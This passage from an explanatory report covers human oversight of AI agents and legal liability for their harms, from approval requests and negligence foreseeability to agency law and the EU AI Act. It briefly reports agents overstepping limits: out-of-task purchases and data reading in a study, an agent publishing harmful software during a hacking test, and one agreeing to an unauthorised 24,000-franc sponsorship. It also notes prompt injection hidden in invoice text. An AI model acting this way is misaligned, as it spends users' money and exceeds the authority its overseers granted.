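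For the invoice agent, a reasonable compromise is to have the clerk approve Monday's list of fifty invoices and have software release only payments that match it exactly. The list would put three payments of 4,900 euros to one supplier next to each other, where the clerk could see that they add up to one large bill. The clerk might still skim the list, so it should highlight new bank accounts and unusual amounts.

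Standing rules avoid repeated requests only if they determine whether an action is allowed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of these, while people who first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked 40%.

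The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". Most decisions therefore came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only excessive actions, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They still felt as much in control as the other groups did. The size of the difference between the groups is uncertain, because participants' decisions had no real consequences and Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later than the other groups. Even so, a payment limit of 5,000 euros decides in advance which payments are too large, while a rule to ask about large payments leaves that decision for later.

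### Critics of human approval

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers make users responsible for overseeing agents without giving them the means to do it. They summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while judging each step, and the agent produces information faster than they can read it. The more work users hand over, the less they practise the skills needed to spot a mistake.

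Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train their agents on them, tired users could reward agents whose requests are easy to approve without much thought. Their evidence that people lose skills comes largely from studies of other kinds of automation and from users' own reports, so it is less direct than the evidence that people miss dangerous requests.

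*The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, makes a similar case from fieldwork in a biology laboratory. An agent there had to calculate the average movement of a group of flies, but it used data from only one fly. By luck, its answer was close enough to pass, and only a review of its steps exposed the mistake. Such reviews are laborious. In another case, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

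Passi and Singh warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others shaped. A stop button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh want developers to let users trace each part of a result back to the steps behind it, and to show only the few signs that matter. Organisations that use agents should secure access to the records and give overseers time, training and authority to stop the work.

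Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, review related actions together, take compulsory breaks and regularly do the task without AI. They also propose that the person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

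Planted errors might reveal that people are inattentive without keeping them attentive for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they were highly confident that their solution was right. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of a warning may fade quickly.

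Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine only returns pages to read, while an agent acts. They agree that better tools would help, but don't think tools alone can deal with exhaustion or a lack of expertise. Their remedies include automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do, so they don't reject Anthropic's approach entirely. The main difference is that they want to restore people's ability to judge, while Anthropic's change reduces how often people have to.

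### Real choice and felt responsibility

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people left with a single option felt less responsible for a crash. The experiment also tested whether narrowing an overseer's choices prevents mistakes. A simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, and participants had seven seconds to choose from the rest. In the first nine situations, the correct action was always still available.

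Removing some of the wrong options did not measurably help, as people with two options chose no more accurately than people with six. Safety improved only when people had a single option, which made them more accurate and faster but left them no real decision to make.

Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this option was probably not a real choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone. Participants held the developer about equally responsible whether or not they had a choice. Those who had a choice divided responsibility among themselves, the AI and its developer. Faas and colleagues worry that overseers who see an AI as a moral agent may wrongly assume that its recommendations account for moral considerations.

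Having a second option was enough to preserve people's sense of responsibility, but that option doesn't help if it can't prevent the harm. A real system would also sometimes grey out the correct action.

Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer when the safest design leaves that person nothing to decide. If software has already decided whether the invoice agent may make a payment, the company gains little by having a clerk press "approve", and it would be unfair to blame the clerk for the result. The clerk has a real decision to make only if they have the power to hold a payment and the time to call the supplier.

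## Foreseeability in the law of negligence

If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier, the company that runs it mostly harms itself. But suppose the company hires a bookkeeping firm to run the agent, and the firm lets the agent update the payee list. A thief poses as a supplier and emails false bank details, and the agent sends the thief 5,000 euros of the company's money. If the contract doesn't settle who bears the loss, the company can sue the firm for negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. The firm will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Courts judge this argument by asking whether a reasonable person in the firm's place would have anticipated the harm, a test called foreseeability.

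### What a claimant has to prove

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists five things that a claimant in the United States has to prove: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care; the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have; the breach in fact caused the harm; the harm was closely enough connected to the breach (proximate cause); and the claimant suffered an injury. English courts go through similar steps. The claimant only has to show a probability above 50%, according to Lawfare, a legal news site.

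Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate cause. A court deciding whether there was a duty may ask whether the defendant should have had people like the claimant in mind. Breach depends on how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, and on what precautions were available. Proximate cause depends on whether the harm that happened was of the same general kind as the foreseeable harm. In the United States a judge decides whether there was a duty, while a jury normally decides breach and proximate cause. A judge who finds there was no duty can therefore end the case before a jury hears it.

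Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi to show that breach doesn't depend on the result. Two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers, though they will owe very different damages.

### The kind of harm and its exact course

Courts mostly ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Four well-known cases show how courts apply this test and where it is hard to apply.

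In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helped a man with a parcel onto a moving train, and the parcel fell. It contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over scales at the far end of the platform, and they struck Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nothing about the parcel suggested danger to someone standing so far away. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that foreseeability should only help decide how far liability extends.

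In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, but the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that this did not make them liable for the fire. Until then, English law had made careless people liable for all the direct results of their carelessness, foreseeable or not.

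In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, and a lamp fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell in and suffered severe burns. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp would burn a child, even though the explosion that caused the burns was unforeseeable.

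A year later, the English Court of Appeal took a narrower view in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A worker knocked a cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The cover broke down chemically, and after a minute or two the liquid erupted and burned another worker. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the employer was not liable. The injured worker would probably have won if the judges had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid", just as the Lords had described the boy's injuries as burns from a lamp. How broadly a court describes the harm can therefore decide the case, and no rule sets how broad the description should be.

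The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, tries to make the choice less arbitrary. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. A hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child is careless because someone may get shot. If the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, the hunter is not liable for the toe, although anyone could foresee that a child might drop something heavy.

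By this standard, the bookkeeping firm was careless because letting an agent change bank details based on an email makes it easy for a thief to divert money, which is what happened. The firm would still have been careless if the thief had hidden the instruction in white text on an invoice, a trick the firm had never heard of.

### Hand's formula

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of how much care is reasonable in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was away. Hand asked whether the owner should have kept someone on board, and said that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

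*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose four suppliers a month announce a new bank account, and the bookkeeping firm could phone each of them on a number it already has. A call costs 10 euros of a clerk's time, so *B* is 40 euros a month. If 1% of the announcements come from thieves, the agent would believe all of them, and each would cost 5,000 euros, then the expected loss is

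4 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 200 euros a month.

If a call always exposes the thief, the firm is negligent for not making the calls. The calls would stop being worthwhile only if fewer than one announcement in 500 were fraudulent.

The formula can also excuse a firm for leaving out a precaution that sounds responsible, because the cost of a precaution should be compared with the loss it would actually prevent. Suppose the agent makes one wrongful payment a month, of 2,000 euros on average, and the firm could have a clerk approve all 200 of the month's payments at 5 euros each. A clerk who caught every mistake would save the firm 2,000 euros a month at a cost of 1,000. But if the clerk caught only 13.6% of them, the rate at which the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, the approvals would still cost 1,000 euros a month and save an average of 272.

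Foreseeability enters the formula through *P* and *L*, which are the values a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand. A second case about the *Wagon Mound*, decided in 1966, shows how much the outcome can depend on *P*. The owners of two ships that burned in the same fire also sued, with evidence that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known of a slight risk that the oil would ignite. (The wharf's owners had good reason not to press this point, since their own welders had kept working beside the oil.) This time the Privy Council held the ship's operators liable because, although the risk was very small, stopping the leak would have cost them nothing.

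Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and juries usually hear only about reasonable care. Some scholars also reject the comparison for physical harm. Abungu cites Gregory Keating, who argues that people should prevent such harm as far as they reasonably can, even when the precautions cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent.

### Errors that a user cannot detect

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) observes that companies that develop AI often say they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) examines the same problem for people who use AI to help them make decisions, such as doctors and financial advisers.

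Some AI tools copy human abilities. If a car's camera fails to recognise a bus, the driver can see the mistake. Other tools are useful because they find patterns that people can't. If such a tool diagnoses a patient with a rare disease that the doctor hadn't considered, she has no sound basis for believing or overruling it. Taking more care at that moment would not help her tell whether the tool is right.

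She could still have been careless in her earlier decision to use the tool. But if that decision was reasonable, Selbst argues, a court can't call her careless for missing an error that nobody could have detected. Holding her responsible anyway would be strict liability, or liability without fault. Under negligence law, injured patients would therefore probably go without compensation, even if the tool made medicine safer overall.

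An explainable system solves part of this problem. Selbst describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Its designers had made it inspectable, and they found that it assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern was real, probably because asthma patients notice breathing problems early and hospitals treat them urgently, but sending these patients home would be dangerous. A doctor who could see the rule and followed it anyway might well be negligent. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known how to interpret the link. An explanation therefore makes an error foreseeable only if the error conflicts with something people already know.

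The experiments on explanations give further reason for caution. Even in the simple decisions that Mayne and colleagues studied, the best self-explanations removed only about a third of a predictor's errors. Experience with a tool may help more than explanations do. Selbst reports that staff at Duke's hospitals developed new intuitions about a sepsis-detection tool after working with it. As users learn where a tool tends to fail, courts can expect them to watch for those failures.

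Selbst concedes that existing law would not usually treat such errors as unforeseeable, because misdiagnosis of a patient is the obvious danger of a diagnostic tool. The practical objection is that a user who knows a tool will sometimes fail can't work out from that what to do in any given case.

Selbst also thought that a person supervising an AI system would stop its stranger actions. In one example, a drone meant to fly to the centre of a circle learned to leave the circle, because its trainers then carried it back to the middle. Selbst argues that a human pilot told to leave the circle would ignore the instruction, and would deserve blame for following it. People who approve an agent's requests have proved much less alert. Courts could require unusual vigilance from them, or only the attention that an average person can sustain. Selbst expects that the first standard would discourage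 people from using such systems and that the second would leave more victims without compensation.

### When a system can do many things

In 2020 Selbst considered it unlikely that AI would cause an unexpected kind of harm, because each system had only one purpose. The legal scholar Ryan Calo had imagined a hybrid car that experiments with ways to save fuel. It learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine overnight in the garage and kills the family with carbon monoxide. The designers had expected crashes and empty tanks, but not carbon monoxide poisoning. Selbst called the example unrealistic for a machine that can only drive, but acknowledged that more autonomous systems with many functions might cause unexpected kinds of harm.

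Today's agents come closer to that description. During a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, which is not an obvious risk of a test against a fictional company. But it is hard to call a harm unforeseeable once it has happened and people have read about it. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, claimants can increasingly point to widely recognised categories of AI risk, such as invented facts, misuse and overreliance. Calo's designers might also struggle in court, because they had given the car the power to start its own engine, and people have long known that running an engine in a closed garage is dangerous.

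### Opacity as a design choice

Abungu thinks developers should never be able to escape liability by relying on their systems' unpredictability, because it would be unfair to excuse them for unpredictability they created. On this argument, developers chose to build systems they can't explain. They used large neural networks instead of simpler models, such as decision trees, because large networks perform better, and they let agents work out their own steps.

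The argument draws on later work by Selbst and two colleagues about how engineers decide what to leave out of a design. The engineer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and leaves the source of the beans to others. In Abungu's view, AI developers similarly specify good performance and leave out whether anyone can understand how the system achieves it.

One objection to Abungu's argument is that developers spend heavily on interpretability. Abungu replies, correctly, that they do so only after choosing an opaque design. But no developer knows how to build a capable agent out of decision trees, so the real alternative was often to build no agent, or one that could do much less. The argument is therefore a good reason to make developers bear some of the risk of a technology they profit from, but it doesn't show that they neglected a safer design that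 would have worked as well.

Abungu proposes a fairly narrow reform, in which judges would recognise a duty of care whenever someone suffers personal injury through the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent. Courts in some states, including New York, look closely at the facts of each case when they decide whether there was a duty. Suppose a hospital's agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In such a state, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular scheduling error, and might win before a jury heard the case. Under Abungu's reform, the developer could still argue before a jury that it took reasonable care, or that the harm was too remote.

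The proposal would not help the company that lost 5,000 euros, because it excludes purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would extend the duty to some financial and emotional injuries if a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. That might cover an agent that tricked a stranger out of money. Ramakrishnan also proposes a malfunction doctrine. If the model did something resembling a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people were entitled to expect, the claimant could reach the jury without further proof of carelessness and would not need to find out what went wrong inside the model.

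Two other scholars support broad categories with less change to the law. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm, and that he applies this standard to proximate cause. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI resembles traditional products in most respects and needs only targeted legal changes. Patients already face similar difficulties in proving that a doctor caused their harm, because it is often unclear whether a different treatment would have saved them.

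### When every harm counts as foreseeable

Defining foreseeable harm in broad categories could stop foreseeability from limiting liability. Everyone knows that an AI agent may malfunction and hurt people. If that knowledge makes an injury foreseeable, a developer can foresee every injury its agent causes. Abungu discusses a related criticism by Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who say that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries asks too much of people. Such a duty is also unlikely to make people more careful, because they can't take precautions against injuries they can't anticipate.

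Abungu replies that foreseeability would still limit liability at the later stages. This reply works for Abungu's own proposal, which changes only duty. But if courts also adopted Weil's broad view of proximate cause, foreseeability could significantly limit liability only at the breach stage, where courts ask whether the defendant took reasonable care.

The breach requirement can partly limit how broadly foreseeable harm is described, because a claimant has to identify something the defendant should have done differently. A person who foresees only that "the agent might malfunction" has no precaution to take except not using the agent, whereas a person who foresees that "the agent might believe a false email about a bank account" can check by phone, and a court can compare the burden of that call with its benefit. A category of harm is therefore too broad for deciding breach if a reasonable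 person who foresaw harm in those terms would still not know what to do about it. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would weaken this limit too, because some claimants could reach a jury without identifying any precaution.

### The UK statement and the first decisions

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. It covers the law of England and Wales, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that it does not bind courts but will probably persuade them. The taskforce sees no conceptual barrier to applying ordinary negligence law to AI. The statement largely keeps the positions of an earlier draft, which the law firm HSF Kramer has summarised in detail.

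The draft acknowledged that AI can reach its objective in surprising ways, and that a reasonable programmer might have struggled to predict how a system would fail. In theory, such behaviour could break the chain of causation between a developer's carelessness and the harm, as an extraordinary natural event can. The taskforce expected courts to be reluctant to accept this argument, because they would rather hold someone liable than no one. It also thought a supplier would very rarely be responsible for someone else's deliberate misuse of a general-purpose system.

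Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the panel's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. A company that sells a finished payment agent is therefore more exposed to liability than one that supplies only the language model inside it.

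A claimant can recover for financial loss only if the defendant assumed responsibility towards them. The bookkeeping firm did so when it agreed to pay the company's bills. The draft said that professionals would probably be negligent if they used AI without checking it properly first or without overseeing its output. It also noted that AI is hard to predict. Courts may accept that only so much checking is reasonable, or decide that the professional should not have used AI for the task at all.

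Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that existing law gives developers far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks.

Few cases have reached the courts, as 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal held the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and the tribunal did not need to know why the chatbot had made the mistake. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025),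 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's negligence claim over her son's suicide proceed against the maker of a chatbot, but did not decide whether the company had been careless. Neither decision settles how courts will treat an agent that does something nobody expected.

### Judging foresight after the harm

Courts judge foreseeability after the harm has happened, when it is hard to ignore how things turned out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, called hindsight bias, in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it an average of 57%. Groups told that one of the other outcomes had occurred likewise gave that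 outcome a higher probability. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the result but asked them to answer as if they did not know it, and the result still influenced their answers.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight bias affects judgements of negligence. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter thought it should. Others learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and more than half of them called the city negligent. Warning people about the bias made no significant difference.

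American courts say they consider only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, but this experiment suggests that an instruction to do so may not be enough. Investigations of AI agents may make the bias worse. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's developer runs the thief's email 40 times and the agent accepts it 34 times. The loss now looks almost inevitable, but before the theft the firm did not have this email. It had to judge how often such emails would arrive and whether they were worth testing for.

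A dated forecast can counter the bias. If the firm recorded, before switching on the agent, which mistakes it expected, how often it expected them, and which precautions it had considered, a court could see how the risk looked at the time. The same document could also help the company prove that the firm had known of the danger. Ramakrishnan warns that liability may therefore discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, and concludes that regulation is also needed before harm occurs. A firm that avoids investigating may still be liable, because courts also ask what the defendant should have known.

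### How much an overseer has to foresee

Negligence law mainly requires predictive knowledge, which can be fairly coarse. The bookkeeping firm should know that its agent may send money to a thief, roughly how likely this is, how much it could cost and what would make it less likely. It doesn't have to predict which email will fool the agent. A failure rate from a test is relevant evidence, but a low rate may not protect the firm if it ignored a well-known danger that the test left out.

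Courts can usually find that a harm was foreseeable without an explanation of the agent's decision. Explanations matter more afterwards, when the claimant has to prove what caused the loss. Even then, the usual question is whether proper care would have prevented the harm. The company can prove that a phone call would have exposed the thief without knowing why the agent believed the email. The Justice Speakers Institute points out that the claimant needs evidence that the breach probably caused the harm, not a perfect explanation. The model's internal workings matter more if the claim is that its developer trained it badly, because the claimant then has to show that better training would have changed what it did.

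An explanation can also change what the firm must do next. If the developer learns that the agent trusts any email with a supplier's logo, the firm can foresee the next theft much more clearly than the first. A court will expect the firm to act on what it knows.

The law does not require a bound on losses, because reasonable care allows for some accidents. But a bound reduces *L* in Hand's formula, which is especially useful when nobody can estimate *P*. Even if the firm does not know how often thieves will fool the agent, it can limit them to 5,000 euros per payment and 40,000 per day. Such limits are easy to add to payment software, so a firm that left them out and lost a client 300,000 euros in an afternoon would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

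## Prior authority, later approval and duties to explain in law

Negligence law mainly requires foresight, but in the law of permission, the knowledge required depends on when permission is given. Someone who grants authority in advance may know very little about the acts it will cover, while someone who approves an act afterwards normally has to know what happened.

### Authority over acts that nobody has listed

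The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. An AI system is not a person and can't agree to anything in this sense, so it is not a legal agent, even if its makers call it an agent. The rules for human agents are only an analogy, but they are useful because they deal with the same problem of letting someone else act without deciding everything oneself.

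Suppose the company employed a bookkeeper instead of the invoice agent. She has authority to make a payment if, when she makes it, she reasonably believes from what the company has told her that it wants the payment made. The company doesn't need to know about the payment. DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, writes in *Ratification* that principals need not consent to each deal, and may even consent to everything a human agent does on their behalf. The law therefore accepts a standing permission from a principal who knows hardly anything about what the agent will do.

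The company can accept this partly because it relies on the bookkeeper's judgement. Her authority ends if circumstances change so much that she should realise the company would no longer want her to act. If she learns that the police have arrested a supplier for sending false invoices, she no longer has authority to pay it, even if its name is still on the approved list. An AI agent might not draw this conclusion, and software that only compares names with the list won't. A company that gives an AI agent as much freedom as a bookkeeper may therefore lose a safeguard that the legal rule depends on.

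The principal has to know more when a human agent has a conflict of interest. If the bookkeeper wants to buy leaflets from her own printing firm, she must disclose the material facts, meaning those that would reasonably affect the company's judgement. She can leave out facts the company says it already knows or doesn't want to know. The company may consent to this purchase, or to a specified type of purchase that is likely to come up in her ordinary work, but not to disloyalty in general.

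Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by an act it told its agent not to take. Suppose a company's bookkeeper has ordered supplies for years, and the company privately tells her to stop. A supplier who doesn't know this can still hold the company to her next order, because the company's own conduct made her appear to have authority.

### Approval after the act

An AI agent can also exceed its instructions while nobody is watching. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* case in which a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. When he told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

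If a human agent had made this deal without authority, the man could have ratified it in the morning. Ratification is later approval of an unauthorized act, and it gives the act the same legal effect as if it had been authorized from the start. In most legal systems, a principal can't ratify only the favorable parts of a deal. A principal who ratifies a contract also takes on the legal consequences of any false statements the human agent made to obtain it.

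Section 4.06 of the *Restatement* covers what the principal must know, and *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, explains the rule. Ratification normally doesn't bind a principal who did not know the material facts, unless the principal knew that facts were missing and approved anyway. A principal takes the same risk by ignoring facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a principal knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and approves its purchase without inspecting it. If the chandelier needs expensive rewiring, the principal bears the cost.

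The case concerned a marketing company, Click Media, that paid other firms to find people who wanted loans. One of these firms sent illegal text messages, and a recipient argued that Click Media had ratified them by accepting the resulting customers without checking how the firm found them. The court disagreed because Click Media did not know that the messages were illegal, and text-message advertising was too common to make a reasonable person suspicious.

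The Ninth Circuit's own model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification* (2025), is stricter. It requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events" and doesn't mention the exception. A jury that followed it literally might excuse a principal who had chosen not to look into the facts.

Principals can also ratify without saying so. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person does this by knowingly accepting the benefit of an obligation that someone else took on for them. But accepting money does not always count as approval. DeMott describes a lawyer who settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had approved the settlement by taking this money, but a Colorado court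 held that the facts needed further investigation before that could be decided.

It makes sense to require more knowledge after an act than before it. The facts about next month's payments don't exist yet when the company hires the bookkeeper, but somebody can look them up by the time it reviews a payment. Ratification also gives the principal an advantage, because a principal who has watched prices move can approve a deal that turned out well and reject one that didn't. In the United States, the other party may therefore withdraw before the principal ratifies, though English law doesn't allow this.

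The company's five-day check of its accounts resembles ratification. Suppose the invoice agent has ordered 4,800 euros' worth of leaflets without authority and paid for them, and the accountant signs off a list that shows only the payee, date and amount. By analogy, the accountant hasn't approved the order by signing, because nothing on the list showed that the agent had placed it. If the accountant had signed a list that marked the payment as having no matching purchase order, the company would be in the same position as the chandelier's buyer.

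A review can therefore count as informed approval only if it shows the reviewer the facts that would matter to them. These are mostly facts about what the agent did, not why it did it. But the reason can matter too, for example if the agent placed the order because a thief told it to by email.

### Knowledge at the time of programming

A court may never have to decide whether a user ratified what a real AI system did, because it can treat the system's act as the user's own. It may then have to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract that no person knew about. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading decision on this.

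Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using a program. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which placed most of the standing offers on the exchange. That program could no longer receive outside prices, and the number of offers fell. The exchange's software then flagged two customers as at risk of being unable to repay the ether, a cryptocurrency, that they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

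B2C2 had set its program to fall back on that price, 10 bitcoin for one ether, if it found too few other offers. This was about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, when the market rate would have brought it about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. A contract can fail if one party is mistaken about its terms and the other knows it, but nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades when they happened. The majority of the court therefore considered what Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote B2C2's program, had known. The program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so its behaviour could be traced to his choices.

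The trial judge considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program. The appeal court extended the period to when the contract was made. Otherwise, someone could discover a flaw after writing a program, leave the program running to profit from the flaw, and escape the consequences.

Boonen did not have to foresee the forgotten update. As in negligence, the kind of event mattered more than its exact course, and the majority said that "Programmers are not expected to be prophets". They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They accepted that he had thought such trades unlikely and had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. They also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange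 would work, not about a term of the contract. The trades therefore stood.

When B2C2's staff saw the trades the next morning, they emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority held that this knowledge came too late to count. One judge, Jonathan Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", dissented. He would have asked what a person in Boonen's position would have thought on learning what had happened. If that person would have seen a fundamental error at once, Mance thought a court should be able to undo the contract, provided that nobody else had relied on it.

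The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results, so a court should not add one afterwards. The majority's rule makes automated contracts more certain, but it let B2C2 keep a huge windfall from an obvious breakdown. Mance's rule exposes courts to hindsight bias. That risk seems small when a price is wrong by a factor of 250, but it would be greater if the price were wrong by a fifth.

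The decision offers limited guidance on AI agents, because their behaviour is not deterministic and so is much weaker evidence of what their programmers had in mind. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

### Unexpected actions under the UN model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, completed in 2024, covers systems that don't always give the same output. It is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user can't avoid this attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. According to UNCITRAL's guide to the law, the drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that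 such systems have a will of their own.

Similarly, California's AB 316 prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence to claims of harm, as Yao notes.

Countries that enact the model law can also choose to include Article 8, on unexpected actions. Under this article, the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

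Suppose the invoice agent can email suppliers and agrees to pay 48,000 euros for leaflets that normally cost 4,800. The supplier should notice the extra zero, so it probably couldn't hold the company to the price. If the agent had agreed to 5,200 euros, the supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the company would have to pay. If the company's developer had already seen the agent add zeros to prices in tests, the company could have expected the mistake, and Article 8 would not protect it.

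Article 8 doesn't specify when the other party must have known. B2C2 didn't know of the mistake when its program made the trades, but recognised it the next morning. Courts applying Article 8 may therefore have to settle the disagreement between Mance and his colleagues again.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Regulators often require firms to know the risks of their work before anything has gone wrong. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation assumes firms can predict these risks, control them and explain any failures. AI systems that act on their own weaken all three assumptions. The knowledge is also split between firms. The developer knows the model's weaknesses, which customers may never hear about, but only each customer knows how it will use the model.

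The EU's AI Act is meant to pass some of this knowledge on. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those used in eight listed areas, such as education, employment and access to essential services. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so these duties would not normally apply to the invoice agent, but they would apply if the company used an AI system to rank job applicants. Under the Act, the developer of such a system is the provider, and the company that uses it is the deployer.

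Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions before use. These must state what the system is for, how accurate it is, which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous or less accurate, and how people can oversee it. This is mostly predictive knowledge. Where relevant, the instructions must also describe any features that help explain the system's output.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, though the experiments on approval requests suggest that awareness may not be enough.

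Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. They are most useful later, when somebody investigates a problem.

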